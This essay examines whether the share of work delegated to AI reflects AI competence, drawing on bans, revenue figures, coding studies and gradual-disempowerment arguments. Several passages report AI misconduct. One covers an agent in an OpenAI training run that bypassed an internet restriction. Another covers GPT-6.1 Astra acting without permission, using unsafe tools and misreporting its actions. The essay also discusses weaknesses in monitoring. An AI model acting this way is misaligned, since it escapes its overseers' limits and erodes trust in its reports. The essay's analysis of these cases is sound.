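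These experiments tested short numerical forecasts and predate today's chatbots. Shaw and Nave's participants showed little sign of aversion and often followed GPT-4o's confident wrong answers.

### When access changes but the model does not

Sudden changes in access separate use from capability more clearly than surveys do. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. ChatGPT was no less capable than before, but people in Italy could no longer use it without getting round the block. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

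In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria, France and Spain. The study covered over 36,000 users during the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after. It found no significant effect on the Italians' overall output, though more experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

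Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. If the ban caused this improvement, they had been delegating too much to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky mention that ChatGPT may instead have simply been a distraction. They also judged experience by the age of a person's GitHub account, which is only a rough guide.

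The ban was far from complete. GitHub Copilot still worked, and searches in Italy for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped. The study also measured output rather than how much work people gave to ChatGPT, so it does not show how far the delegated share fell. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian developers' output halved for two working days. That estimate was based on releases of finished software, which are rarer events, and the 2024 paper supersedes it.

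Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. The share of lawful therapy handed to AI would therefore stay at zero even if a chatbot became better than every therapist in the state. People can still tell a general chatbot about their troubles, but a survey of therapists would not capture those conversations.

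Illinois legislators were worried about harm from chatbots, so the law they passed is not evidence that AI could do the work. A ban reduces the share of work handed to AI to zero whether or not the systems it blocks could do it.

OpenAI restricted its own use of AI in September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

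OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access. Earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

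During the pause, models that OpenAI had already trained did less work with tools but lost no ability. The pause in training, however, may have delayed the next gain in capability. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks earlier in the summer to strengthen its safeguards. A long enough pause in training would eventually affect capability as well as use.

### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

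OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal safety tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

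Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, linked part of the problem to an improvement in the model, which had become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it finished a difficult task. A model that gives up at every obstacle will rarely exceed its authority, but it won't finish much work either. Developers want a model to work around software faults but stop when it lacks permission, and Jain said this balance is hard to find.

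Whether GPT-6.1 Astra was more competent than its predecessor depends on whether competence includes staying within the limits of a task. One can argue that it does, because the limits are part of the job. Few people would call a bookkeeper competent if she prepared a perfect tax return and then moved the client's money without asking. One can also argue that the two are separate, because a system may be able to respect a limit and still not do so, and because its owner can often prevent the damage without changing the model, for example by withholding the bank password.

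This choice affects what the delegated share measures. Suppose, for example, that the bookkeeping firm's current system gets 85% of jobs of a certain kind right and exceeds its authority on 0.2% of them. A new system gets 95% right but exceeds its authority on 2%. An ordinary error costs $200, and an unauthorised action costs $2,000.

| Average cost per job | Current system | New system | Bookkeeper |
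|---|---|---|---|
| Running and checking, or wages | $20 | $20 | $60 |
| Ordinary errors | $30 | $10 | – |
| Unauthorised actions | $4 | $40 | – |
| Total | $54 | $70 | $60 |

The manager would give all these jobs to the current system. If the supplier replaced it with the new one, she would take them all back, and the delegated share would drop from 100% to zero. Yet competence would have risen from 85% to 95%, if it means only doing the job correctly.

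If competence includes staying within scope, whether the new system is better depends on how failures are counted. The proportion of jobs done correctly and without overstepping still rises, from about 85% to 93%, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated. The new system is worse only when the manager weighs failures by the damage they do, with losses averaging $50 a job instead of $34. The share of work handed to AI then moves in the right direction, but it measures skill and conduct together, so anyone who reads it as a measure of skill alone will still be misled.

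Managers might delegate less to the model because it reports its own actions poorly, even if it never overstepped. A manager who can't rely on a system's report has to check its records herself. In the original bookkeeping example, doubling the cost of checking from $15 to $30 would lower the tolerated error rate from 20% to 12.5%, and the delegated share from 40% to 25%.

By this reasoning, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was not under-delegation for jobs where the expected damage outweighed the benefit. But the damage depends on how a customer sets up the model. If the bookkeeping firm gave the new system no access to bank accounts or outgoing email, an unauthorised action might cost only $200. Each job would then cost an average of $34, less than with either the current system or a bookkeeper. OpenAI's decision also kept the model from customers who could limit the damage in this way.

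## Arguments over what low or high adoption proves

Laws, liability and habit can all keep work from capable AI, so low adoption seems to be weak evidence that AI is incapable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks people use this as an excuse. When AI does little paid work outside coding, its defenders often say that any new technology takes time to diffuse, or spread through the economy. Patel calls this "cope". His argument has five steps:

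1. An AI system as able as a human worker would be easier for a company to take on than a new employee.
2. Companies take on employees all the time, and pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year.
3. Companies would therefore pay trillions of dollars a year for such a system.
4. They actually pay AI developers a tiny fraction of that.
5. So today's AI is not as able as a human worker.

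Patel's conclusion is about full human equivalence. Patel sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Systems that could automate 5% and 60% of those jobs would both fall short, so the argument can't be used to distinguish between them.

Patel goes further and writes that current models are "nowhere near" as capable as knowledge workers. He infers the size of the gap from how little companies pay for AI. That inference works only if payments rise roughly in step with capability. There is reason to doubt that they do, because, as Patel writes in a longer version of his essay, the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, and the work has "O-ring dynamics", meaning that one weak link can spoil the whole.

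For example, a job might have ten steps, and clients might accept an AI system only if it gets all ten right at least 80% of the time. A system that gets each step right half the time would complete 0.1% of jobs correctly, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 74%, so neither would get any work. At 98% per step, the system would complete 82% of jobs correctly and could get all of the work. Payments would stay at zero while accuracy per step rose from 50% to 97%.

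### Whether AI would be easier to take on than a person

Patel gives several reasons for his first step. A human-like system could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. Employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a company could run another copy of a model it had already vetted.

He also borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join the economy immediately and says AGI will be able to do whatever they do. Forecasts depend heavily on which comparison is used. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* starts from agriculture, which took thousands of years to spread, and industry, which took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades. A commenter on the essay replies that a new technology would take decades,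 but an educated, enterprising immigrant needs only years.

Real immigrants, however, often have to wait for work permits, and a surgeon who trained abroad may have to sit exams and repeat years of supervised practice before she can operate. If she drives a taxi in the meantime, the number of operations she performs does not measure her skill. An AI system may have no way to qualify at all, because licensing laws generally provide only for people.

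A person can also be held responsible. A careless surgeon can lose her job, licence and savings, which gives her employer some assurance that she will take care. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose, so the employer or the supplier has to answer for its mistakes. AI could match people at every task and still lack this advantage, because accountability isn't a skill. Copying a vetted model also has a drawback, because every copy has the same faults. If a bookkeeper misunderstands a tax rule, she gets her own clients' returns wrong, but a thousand copies of a model would repeat the mistake for all their clients.

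Patel could reply that plenty of knowledge work needs no licence and that mistakes in it do little harm. Companies could give all of that work to a human-equivalent system, so permits and liability alone cannot explain why they pay AI developers so little. Patel has also run into a limit unrelated to rules. In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says he has tried for years to build AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models do "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he can't help them improve over time as he could an employee, so he still hires people.

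### How quickly payment follows capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which came out before Patel's essay. They expect companies to adopt AI about as slowly as earlier technologies such as electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They also argue, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, that each round of AI progress will have to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

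If they are right, low adoption is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but it suggests that further gains in capability will come slowly. Their comparison fits AI used as a tool better than the human-like worker in Patel's argument. A human-equivalent AI could help a company reorganise its work, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. Managers would still have to agree to the changes and pay for them.

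Replying to Patel in the February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that AI has not reached AGI. If a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, he said, everyone in Washington would know. He and Patel disagreed about how quickly companies would start paying for it.

Amodei describes adoption as "fast, but not infinitely fast". He says Claude Code is easy to set up, yet start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company must complete legal, security and compliance checks, and its leaders must justify the spending and plan how to introduce the tool to thousands of developers. Both kinds of company can buy the same product at the same time, so this is useful evidence of a delay unrelated to capability. But Amodei is describing his own customers, and Claude Code may also suit start-ups' work better.

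Patel grants that such obstacles would cause "a slight slowdown". Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the capability. He could stretch that estimate to five years, but is sceptical that it would take so long. He says Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and its revenue came to only $800 billion, so he buys less than his forecast of capability alone would justify.

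What low revenue proves depends on how long companies would take to start paying trillions for human-equivalent AI once it went on sale. If they would take weeks, low revenue in December 2025 shows that no such AI was on sale at the time. If they would take two years, it shows only that none was on sale in December 2023, which hardly anyone disputes. The revenue figures cannot show how long companies would take.

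### Laboratory revenue against wages

Patel's fourth step can be checked with arithmetic. The table compares the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic with two wage totals. The first is $30 trillion for knowledge workers, an assumed figure that fits his "tens of trillions". The second is $50 trillion, which he mentions in the interview as a lower figure for all human wages.

| Basis | Combined revenue per year | $30 trillion is larger by | $50 trillion is larger by |
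|---|---|---|---|
| Run rates at the end of 2025 | about $29 billion | 1,000 times | 1,700 times |
| Run rates reported in August and September 2026 | about $135 billion | 220 times | 370 times |
| Revenue for July to September 2026, multiplied by four | about $108 billion | 280 times | 460 times |

Patel wrote that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, which would mean combined revenue of only $3 billion against $30 trillion in wages. The gap at the time was closer to three orders of magnitude. It has since shrunk by more than two-thirds, but it is still enormous, so the fourth step holds.

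The run rates in the first two rows are unaudited. A run rate multiplies recent revenue, often a single month's, up to a full year, so at a fast-growing company it is well above actual income. Anthropic's run rate reached $9 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025, but the company booked about $4.6 billion for the year, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

The third row uses more recent figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) takes Anthropic's $16.96 billion from a filing with the US securities regulator, although quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed person for OpenAI's figure and notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

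OpenAI accounts for most of the difference between the two 2026 totals. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, whereas four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion. If both figures were right and used the same definition, OpenAI would have had to earn about two and a half times as much in September as in August. More likely, the higher figure included something else, such as contracts customers had signed but not yet paid for.

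### Revenue is price times quantity

Even if companies handed all their knowledge work to AI, they would probably not pay $30 trillion for it. In the bookkeeping example, a job costs $60 when a bookkeeper does it and $5 to run on the AI system. At that ratio, AI developers would earn $2.5 trillion for doing all the work. That is about 23 times the $108 billion in the table, while $30 trillion is about 280 times. The ratio is invented, but some such discount is likely because developers undercut one another, and Patel himself expects competition between them to "stay fierce". Companies might be willing to pay trillions for human-equivalent AI and still get it for much less.

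Anthropic uses a similar measure for the opposite purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* that the company puts its potential market at $30 trillion. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* says that Anthropic reportedly counted the work itself, including legal work and accounting, and calls the total a ceiling rather than a forecast. An investor can therefore see the gap between revenue and wages as room for AI to grow, while Patel sees it as a sign that AI isn't good enough.

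Falling prices can also hide growing delegation. The Straits Times lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons OpenAI regained momentum. If the average price fell by 40% while revenue rose by 50%, customers bought two and a half times as much as before. If they had bought only two-thirds more, revenue would not have changed, and someone who looked only at revenue would have concluded that adoption had stalled.

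PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that costs half as much as two others OpenAI sells and is meant for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing. A company that moves its invoices to Terra from one of the more expensive models may pay OpenAI half as much, even though AI still handles every invoice.

A developer's revenue responds mainly to how good its models are compared with its rivals' models. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks one reason was that its models were weaker relative to competitors', since users disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and claims that demand is seasonal. A developer's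 growth can therefore slow because AI has improved, if the improvement came from a rival.

### Whether low use just means low demand

According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo followed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in arguing that AI models can do far more than people use them for. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, suggests that low use instead reflects a lack of clear product-market fit, which means meeting a need strong enough for many people to keep using a product. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes from *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans writes that a product people use a couple of times a week at most has not changed their lives. To him, talk of a capability gap looks like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit".

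Evans also pointed out that at least 90% of ChatGPT's users did not pay. That share has barely changed, as PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people now pay, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But not paying is an ambiguous sign, because the free version may already do everything a person wants.

Evans is right that low use does not by itself show a capability gap, and low demand isn't evidence of low capability either. Even a chatbot that solves differential equations well is of little use to someone who never needs to solve one.

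His explanation is much weaker for the work Patel discusses. Companies already pay people to keep accounts and review contracts, so they clearly want that work done. If they don't give it to AI, the reason must be something else, such as the AI's competence, cost, risk or the time it takes to change.

### What paid and repeated use proves

Optimists, by contrast, argue that if companies keep paying for AI and buy more of it, it must be doing the work well. They can point to Anthropic's IPO filing. Financial Express reports that the company's "net revenue retention" reached about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, according to Khaleej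 Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

The fact that so many companies keep spending more on AI strongly suggests that it is of some use, but total spending gives most weight to the biggest spenders. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's top five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Spending can also rise because agents use more tokens per job or because employers reward heavy use. Payment is good evidence of competence only under certain conditions.

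High adoption is evidence that AI does a task well only if buyers can see its errors. Repeated use isn't enough to reveal them. Developers in METR's first trial used AI for weeks without noticing that it slowed them down, and Klarna could see how many chats its assistant handled long before it decided that quality had suffered.

High adoption is evidence of what AI can do only if buyers also bear the cost of its errors. A bookkeeping firm that pays only $500 of each $20,000 loss from a wrong tax return will be willing to renew its subscription to a system that harms its clients.

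The third condition is that buyers can give the work back to people. Business Today reports that many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contract, so they can leave when they like, but a client that moves to OpenAI is still using AI. When the owner of the bookkeeping firm sent all 100 jobs to AI, the firm lost $1,000 a month compared with doing them by hand. If it has since dismissed its bookkeepers, and replacing them would cost $30,000, it would take two and a half years to recover that money, so the firm may keep paying for a system it regrets buying.

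Even when all three conditions hold, payment proves only that AI does the work well enough for the price, meaning its error rate is below the tolerated rate. The tolerated rate was 20% for an ordinary bookkeeping job and 0.2% for a tax return, but it is 80% for a rough draft on which an error costs only $50. A well-informed firm could sensibly pay year after year for drafts that are wrong three times out of four. The same amount spent on tax returns would be far better evidence of competence.

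### When the share comes close to a floor or a ceiling

If a company gives AI 40% of its work, one person may conclude that AI can do at least that much, and another that it can do no more. Neither conclusion follows from the share alone. When the owner sent every job to AI, the share was 100%, although only 40 of the 100 jobs were worth delegating. The share was 20% when the law barred half the jobs, although the system could still do 40 of the 100 well enough.

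When buyers see AI's errors, bear the consequences and can switch back, as the café owner can, the share of work they hand to AI is close to a lower bound on what it can do. If she has given the system 60% of her invoices for a year and is satisfied, it can probably handle at least those invoices well enough for her.

The share of work handed to AI is close to the most AI could do only when nothing but its competence limits delegation. The rules must allow AI to do the work, running and checking it must be inexpensive, and someone must have recently tried it on the work people still do. If the café owner tested every new version on all of last month's invoices and kept back only the kinds it got wrong, the 60% she hands over would be close to the most it could do for her. Most managers don't test AI on the work they haven't given it.

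Both limits apply only to the kind of work in question, so the café's 60% doesn't show whether the same system could prepare a tax return. Across a whole economy, the share is most useful as evidence against extreme claims. If AI companies' revenue stayed far below a trillion dollars for many years, it would be very hard to argue that they had long been selling a system that could do nearly every knowledge worker's job. It would be much easier to argue that the system could do half of those jobs, since law, liability, low prices and slow reorganisation might explain the rest of the revenue shortfall.

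## From single decisions to the competence of many AI systems together

The share of an economy's work that goes to AI is an average of millions of decisions like the café owner's, and it depends on how much weight each kind of work gets. It does not measure what all the AI systems can do together, which depends on how the pieces of work fit.

### When the mix of work changes

Imagine an economy with two sectors of equal size. Software firms delegate 60% of their work to AI and builders delegate 10%, so the overall share is 35%. If software grows to 70% of the economy, the overall share rises to 45%, although neither sector delegates more of its work. Even if software firms cut back to 55% and builders to 8% during that growth, the overall share would still rise to about 41%.

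The mix of sectors can also make AI's progress look like a retreat. Suppose each sector sells $100 billion a year, and AI then halves the price of software while customers buy the same amount. Software now accounts for $50 billion of $150 billion in sales, so the sales-weighted share of work handed to AI drops from 35% to about 27%.

Statisticians can deal with both problems by keeping the original weights. The share then stays at 35% when only the sizes or prices change, and falls to 31.5% when both sectors cut back. But this requires a separate figure for each sector, and few published shares come with those figures.

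### More code, few more releases

Even with a constant mix, the share measures activity rather than results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who took up AI coding tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and hand back a finished proposal.

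The table shows what developers produced about five to seven months after adoption, as a multiple of what they would have produced without the tools. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a program, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| What was counted | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
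| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because only the commits figure includes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

The developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked whether this timing could explain the gain by looking at two products without AI. Developers who bought a paid GitHub plan had no lasting increase in commits, while those who took up Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting increase of about 23%. Busy periods probably explain only a small part of the gain after adopting AI.

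The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found that each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no time to discover them. If people lack the time, the ratings are weak evidence of how well AI writes apps.

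*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, of which roughly 40 were AI-authored. If developers had still written 21 themselves, a 90% AI share would have meant about 210 a month per developer.

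Some of the doubling had causes other than AI. He and colleagues attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI when they compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers in the same month, and some of their other methods gave smaller estimates. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work to meet the target, but He and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure what the extra code achieved.

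The mix of work matters inside a single company too. Developers' output rose by 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was too small to distinguish from chance. A company with many new projects would seem to have more capable AI than a company that maintains old software, even if both used the same model.

### How one weak step limits the whole

The company's pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%.

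Patel's "O-ring dynamics" refers to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model multiplies the quality of all the steps in a job. A system that gets nine of ten steps right 90% of the time and the tenth 50% of the time completes 19% of jobs correctly. Raising the nine good steps to 99% brings this to 46%, and making them perfect brings it to 50%. Testing each step separately would then show nine excellent scores out of ten, even though the system still fails half its jobs.

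A weak step can limit quantity as well. In Demirer and colleagues' version, each stage of software production combines what the previous stage delivers with human effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage's output responds to what it receives. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. When *σ* is zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort. Demirer and colleagues chose 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ* because these values best fit the autocomplete results.

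With those values, 3.3 times as much code leads to about 1.55 times as many changed files, and unlimited code leads to only 1.59 times as many. After all five later stages, releases rise by about 9% in either case. Developers with autocomplete actually made 10% more releases. Demirer and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified. It assumes that people don't move their effort to the stages that need it. Agents also help with later stages, which may be why all the tools together raised releases by 30%.

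This makes the delegated share a bad guide to output. Suppose preparing a tax return takes ten steps, and AI does nine of them. It could prepare 200 returns a week, but a partner has to sign each one and has time for only 20. Making the AI faster would not help the firm finish more returns. If the firm let the AI sign too, its share of the steps would rise from 90% to 100%, while the number of finished returns would rise tenfold.

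That tenfold rise would occur whether or not the AI was fit to sign. The same ambiguity arose when the software company eased its own bottleneck by raising the proportion of pull requests that AI reviewed from about 19% to 84%. The AI reviewers may have been good enough, or the company may have accepted less scrutiny. He and colleagues found no rise in the proportion of changes that developers reversed, which is somewhat reassuring, but counting reversals would not detect faults that take years to cause trouble.

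### When the same models do more together

People can also get more out of AI systems without improving any of the models. The café's invoice system, the dairy's billing system and the bank's fraud checker might keep sending each other queries about a disputed delivery. If their developers agreed on a common format for disputes and on which system decides, the three could settle disputes that they previously could not, although each would still get the same score when tested alone.

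This is a gain in aggregate capability, because the deployed systems can do something together that they could not do before. Similarly, a hospital can become able to perform transplants by reorganising its existing staff. The models already had the necessary abilities, and anybody could have connected the systems earlier, but the café owner could not have had a dispute settled this way until someone worked out the arrangement.

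A price cut is different. If the systems could already settle disputes for $50 each and the price drops to $5, the café owner will delegate more of them, but she could have had the same result before by paying more.

The distinction between price and capability is less clear when a lower price allows many attempts. A system that solves a hard problem 5% of the time will solve it at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time, and an automatic check may be able to pick out the right answer. Those 50 attempts cost $250 at $5 each, but only $5 at 10 cents each. The price cut greatly increases what the system can do for $5, though not what it can do with unlimited money. A claim about aggregate capability should therefore state the budget.

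Researchers disagree about how much of the recent gain comes from organisation and experience. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they adopted AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. The researchers could not link the increase to better models. When they tested an invented release date, in a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

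Demirer and colleagues mainly credit the models. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain declined and levelled off, then rose sharply once Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. But teams have little to reorganise when they use autocomplete, so this comparison can't rule out learning as a cause of the rise among people who use agents. The result from He and colleagues may arise because productive developers use AI more, rather than because AI makes them more productive. Both explanations are probably partly right. The two studies also measure developers using coding tools, not groups of agents working together, where organisation might matter more.

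### Why the share can stay high after its cause has gone

Work handed to AI because of a temporary price cut does not always return to people when the price rises again. Suppose two identical bookkeeping firms can have a job done by AI for $55, including the cost of errors, or by a bookkeeper for $60. The first firm moves all its work to AI and dismisses its bookkeepers, while the second never gets round to switching. The cost of using AI then rises to $65 per job.

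The first firm would save only $500 a month on its 100 jobs by returning to bookkeepers, too little to justify $30,000 in hiring costs, so it will probably stay with AI. The two firms have the same software, prices and kind of work and differ only in their histories, yet one has a delegated share of 100% and the other 0%.

Taking work back is harder still if people have lost the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of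 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised and covered only three months before and three months after, so the patients may have differed or something else may have changed at the centres. Some evidence also points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The Polish result is a reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it does not prove that skill loss is common.

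If the loss is real, it lowers the standard an AI system has to meet to stay in use. Suppose doctors using a mediocre system find adenomas in 25% of patients. They found them in 28.4% before the system arrived, so the hospital should not have bought it. But if they would now find them in only 22.4% without it, switching it off would reduce detection further, at least until they regained the skill, so the hospital has a good reason to keep using it.

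Skills can decline before AI can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If young people expect AI to take over bookkeeping, fewer will train as bookkeepers, and firms will spend less on teaching bookkeeping. A few years later, firms may have to use AI because they cannot find bookkeepers, even if the AI is worse than everyone expected.

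### Whether people could lose influence to systems no better than they are

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a much larger loss. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, staff the police and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them, even if no AI system seeks power. They may remain prosperous but have less and less say or, in the extreme case, become unable to secure even basic necessities.

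The argument depends on AI being "more competitive" than people in almost every role, which is not quite the same as being more competent. Some of the advantages Kulveit and colleagues list have nothing to do with doing the work better. Employers can copy an AI system cheaply, run it all night, and avoid minimum wages and social security contributions. They also point out that people already use AI widely in culture because it is cheap and can tailor its output, even though the best human writers and artists may do better work.

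Other parts of the argument do require great competence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand over decisions because AI will eventually decide better and faster, and in their extreme outcome the economy can run without human labour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a similar tension. It lists the AI's competence as "variable" for gradual loss of control, but its diagram of how this happens begins with AI capability leading to widespread use.

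People could lose some influence to systems that are no better than they are. A strike works because the employer loses money while the staff are out. If an AI system can do the job badly for a month, the employer loses less and the staff have less bargaining power, even if nobody would want to use the system permanently. A council might let an AI system decide planning applications because it is cheaper than human officers and about as accurate. Residents would then have nobody to persuade, and the council might no longer employ anyone who could explain or overrule a decision.

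An obvious objection is that people would withdraw systems that did their work badly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader objection, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and push back. This seems most likely where AI fails visibly, because this gives people something to object to. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both brought people back after customer service suffered.

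Kulveit and colleagues reply to the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. They say that companies profiting from AI would spend money to influence politics and public opinion, and that those who refused to hand work to AI would lose out to those who did. The second point is weaker when the AI is incompetent, because a firm that uses a bad system should lose out to one that doesn't. It holds mainly where errors are discovered late or harm someone else, as with the tax returns. Klarna and the bank could also still find people to do the work, which would be much harder for a council that had lost its planning officers ten years earlier.

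So cheap or over-trusted systems could plausibly cause people to lose influence in particular institutions for a long time. It is much harder to see how they could cause an extreme, permanent loss of influence. If AI could not keep power stations and food supplies running, those industries would need people again, and those people would regain bargaining power. The weak steps that limit what AI systems can produce together therefore also protect human influence. This protection is limited, because the breakdown could do great harm before anyone had relearned the work.

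### A better guide to dependence than to competence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These figures are meant to measure human influence rather than AI's competence, which is a more defensible use of a share. A firm may delegate work because AI is subsidised, because its managers trust AI too much or because its bookkeepers have left. Such delegation is poor evidence that AI is competent, but the firm still relies on AI for that work.

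Dependence also involves what people would lose if the AI stopped and how quickly they could replace it. Italian developers' overall output held up when Italy blocked ChatGPT, so they did not depend on it much, however much work they had been giving it. The café owner delegates 60% of her invoices but could enter them all herself in a few evenings. A hospital might delegate only 5% of its work, such as checking prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, but have no pharmacist left who could do it. The hospital would depend on AI far more than the café owner does.

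## How to separate competence from cost and trust in the data

To work out how much of a delegated share is due to competence, an analyst needs to know how the publisher calculated the share and what other data exist on the same work. Anthropic has published more about its method and more related data than most companies, so its R&D Automation Index is a good test case.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

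In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborates with staff on more than 90% of the work, and does none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic calculated these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, and used Claude models to rate the work.

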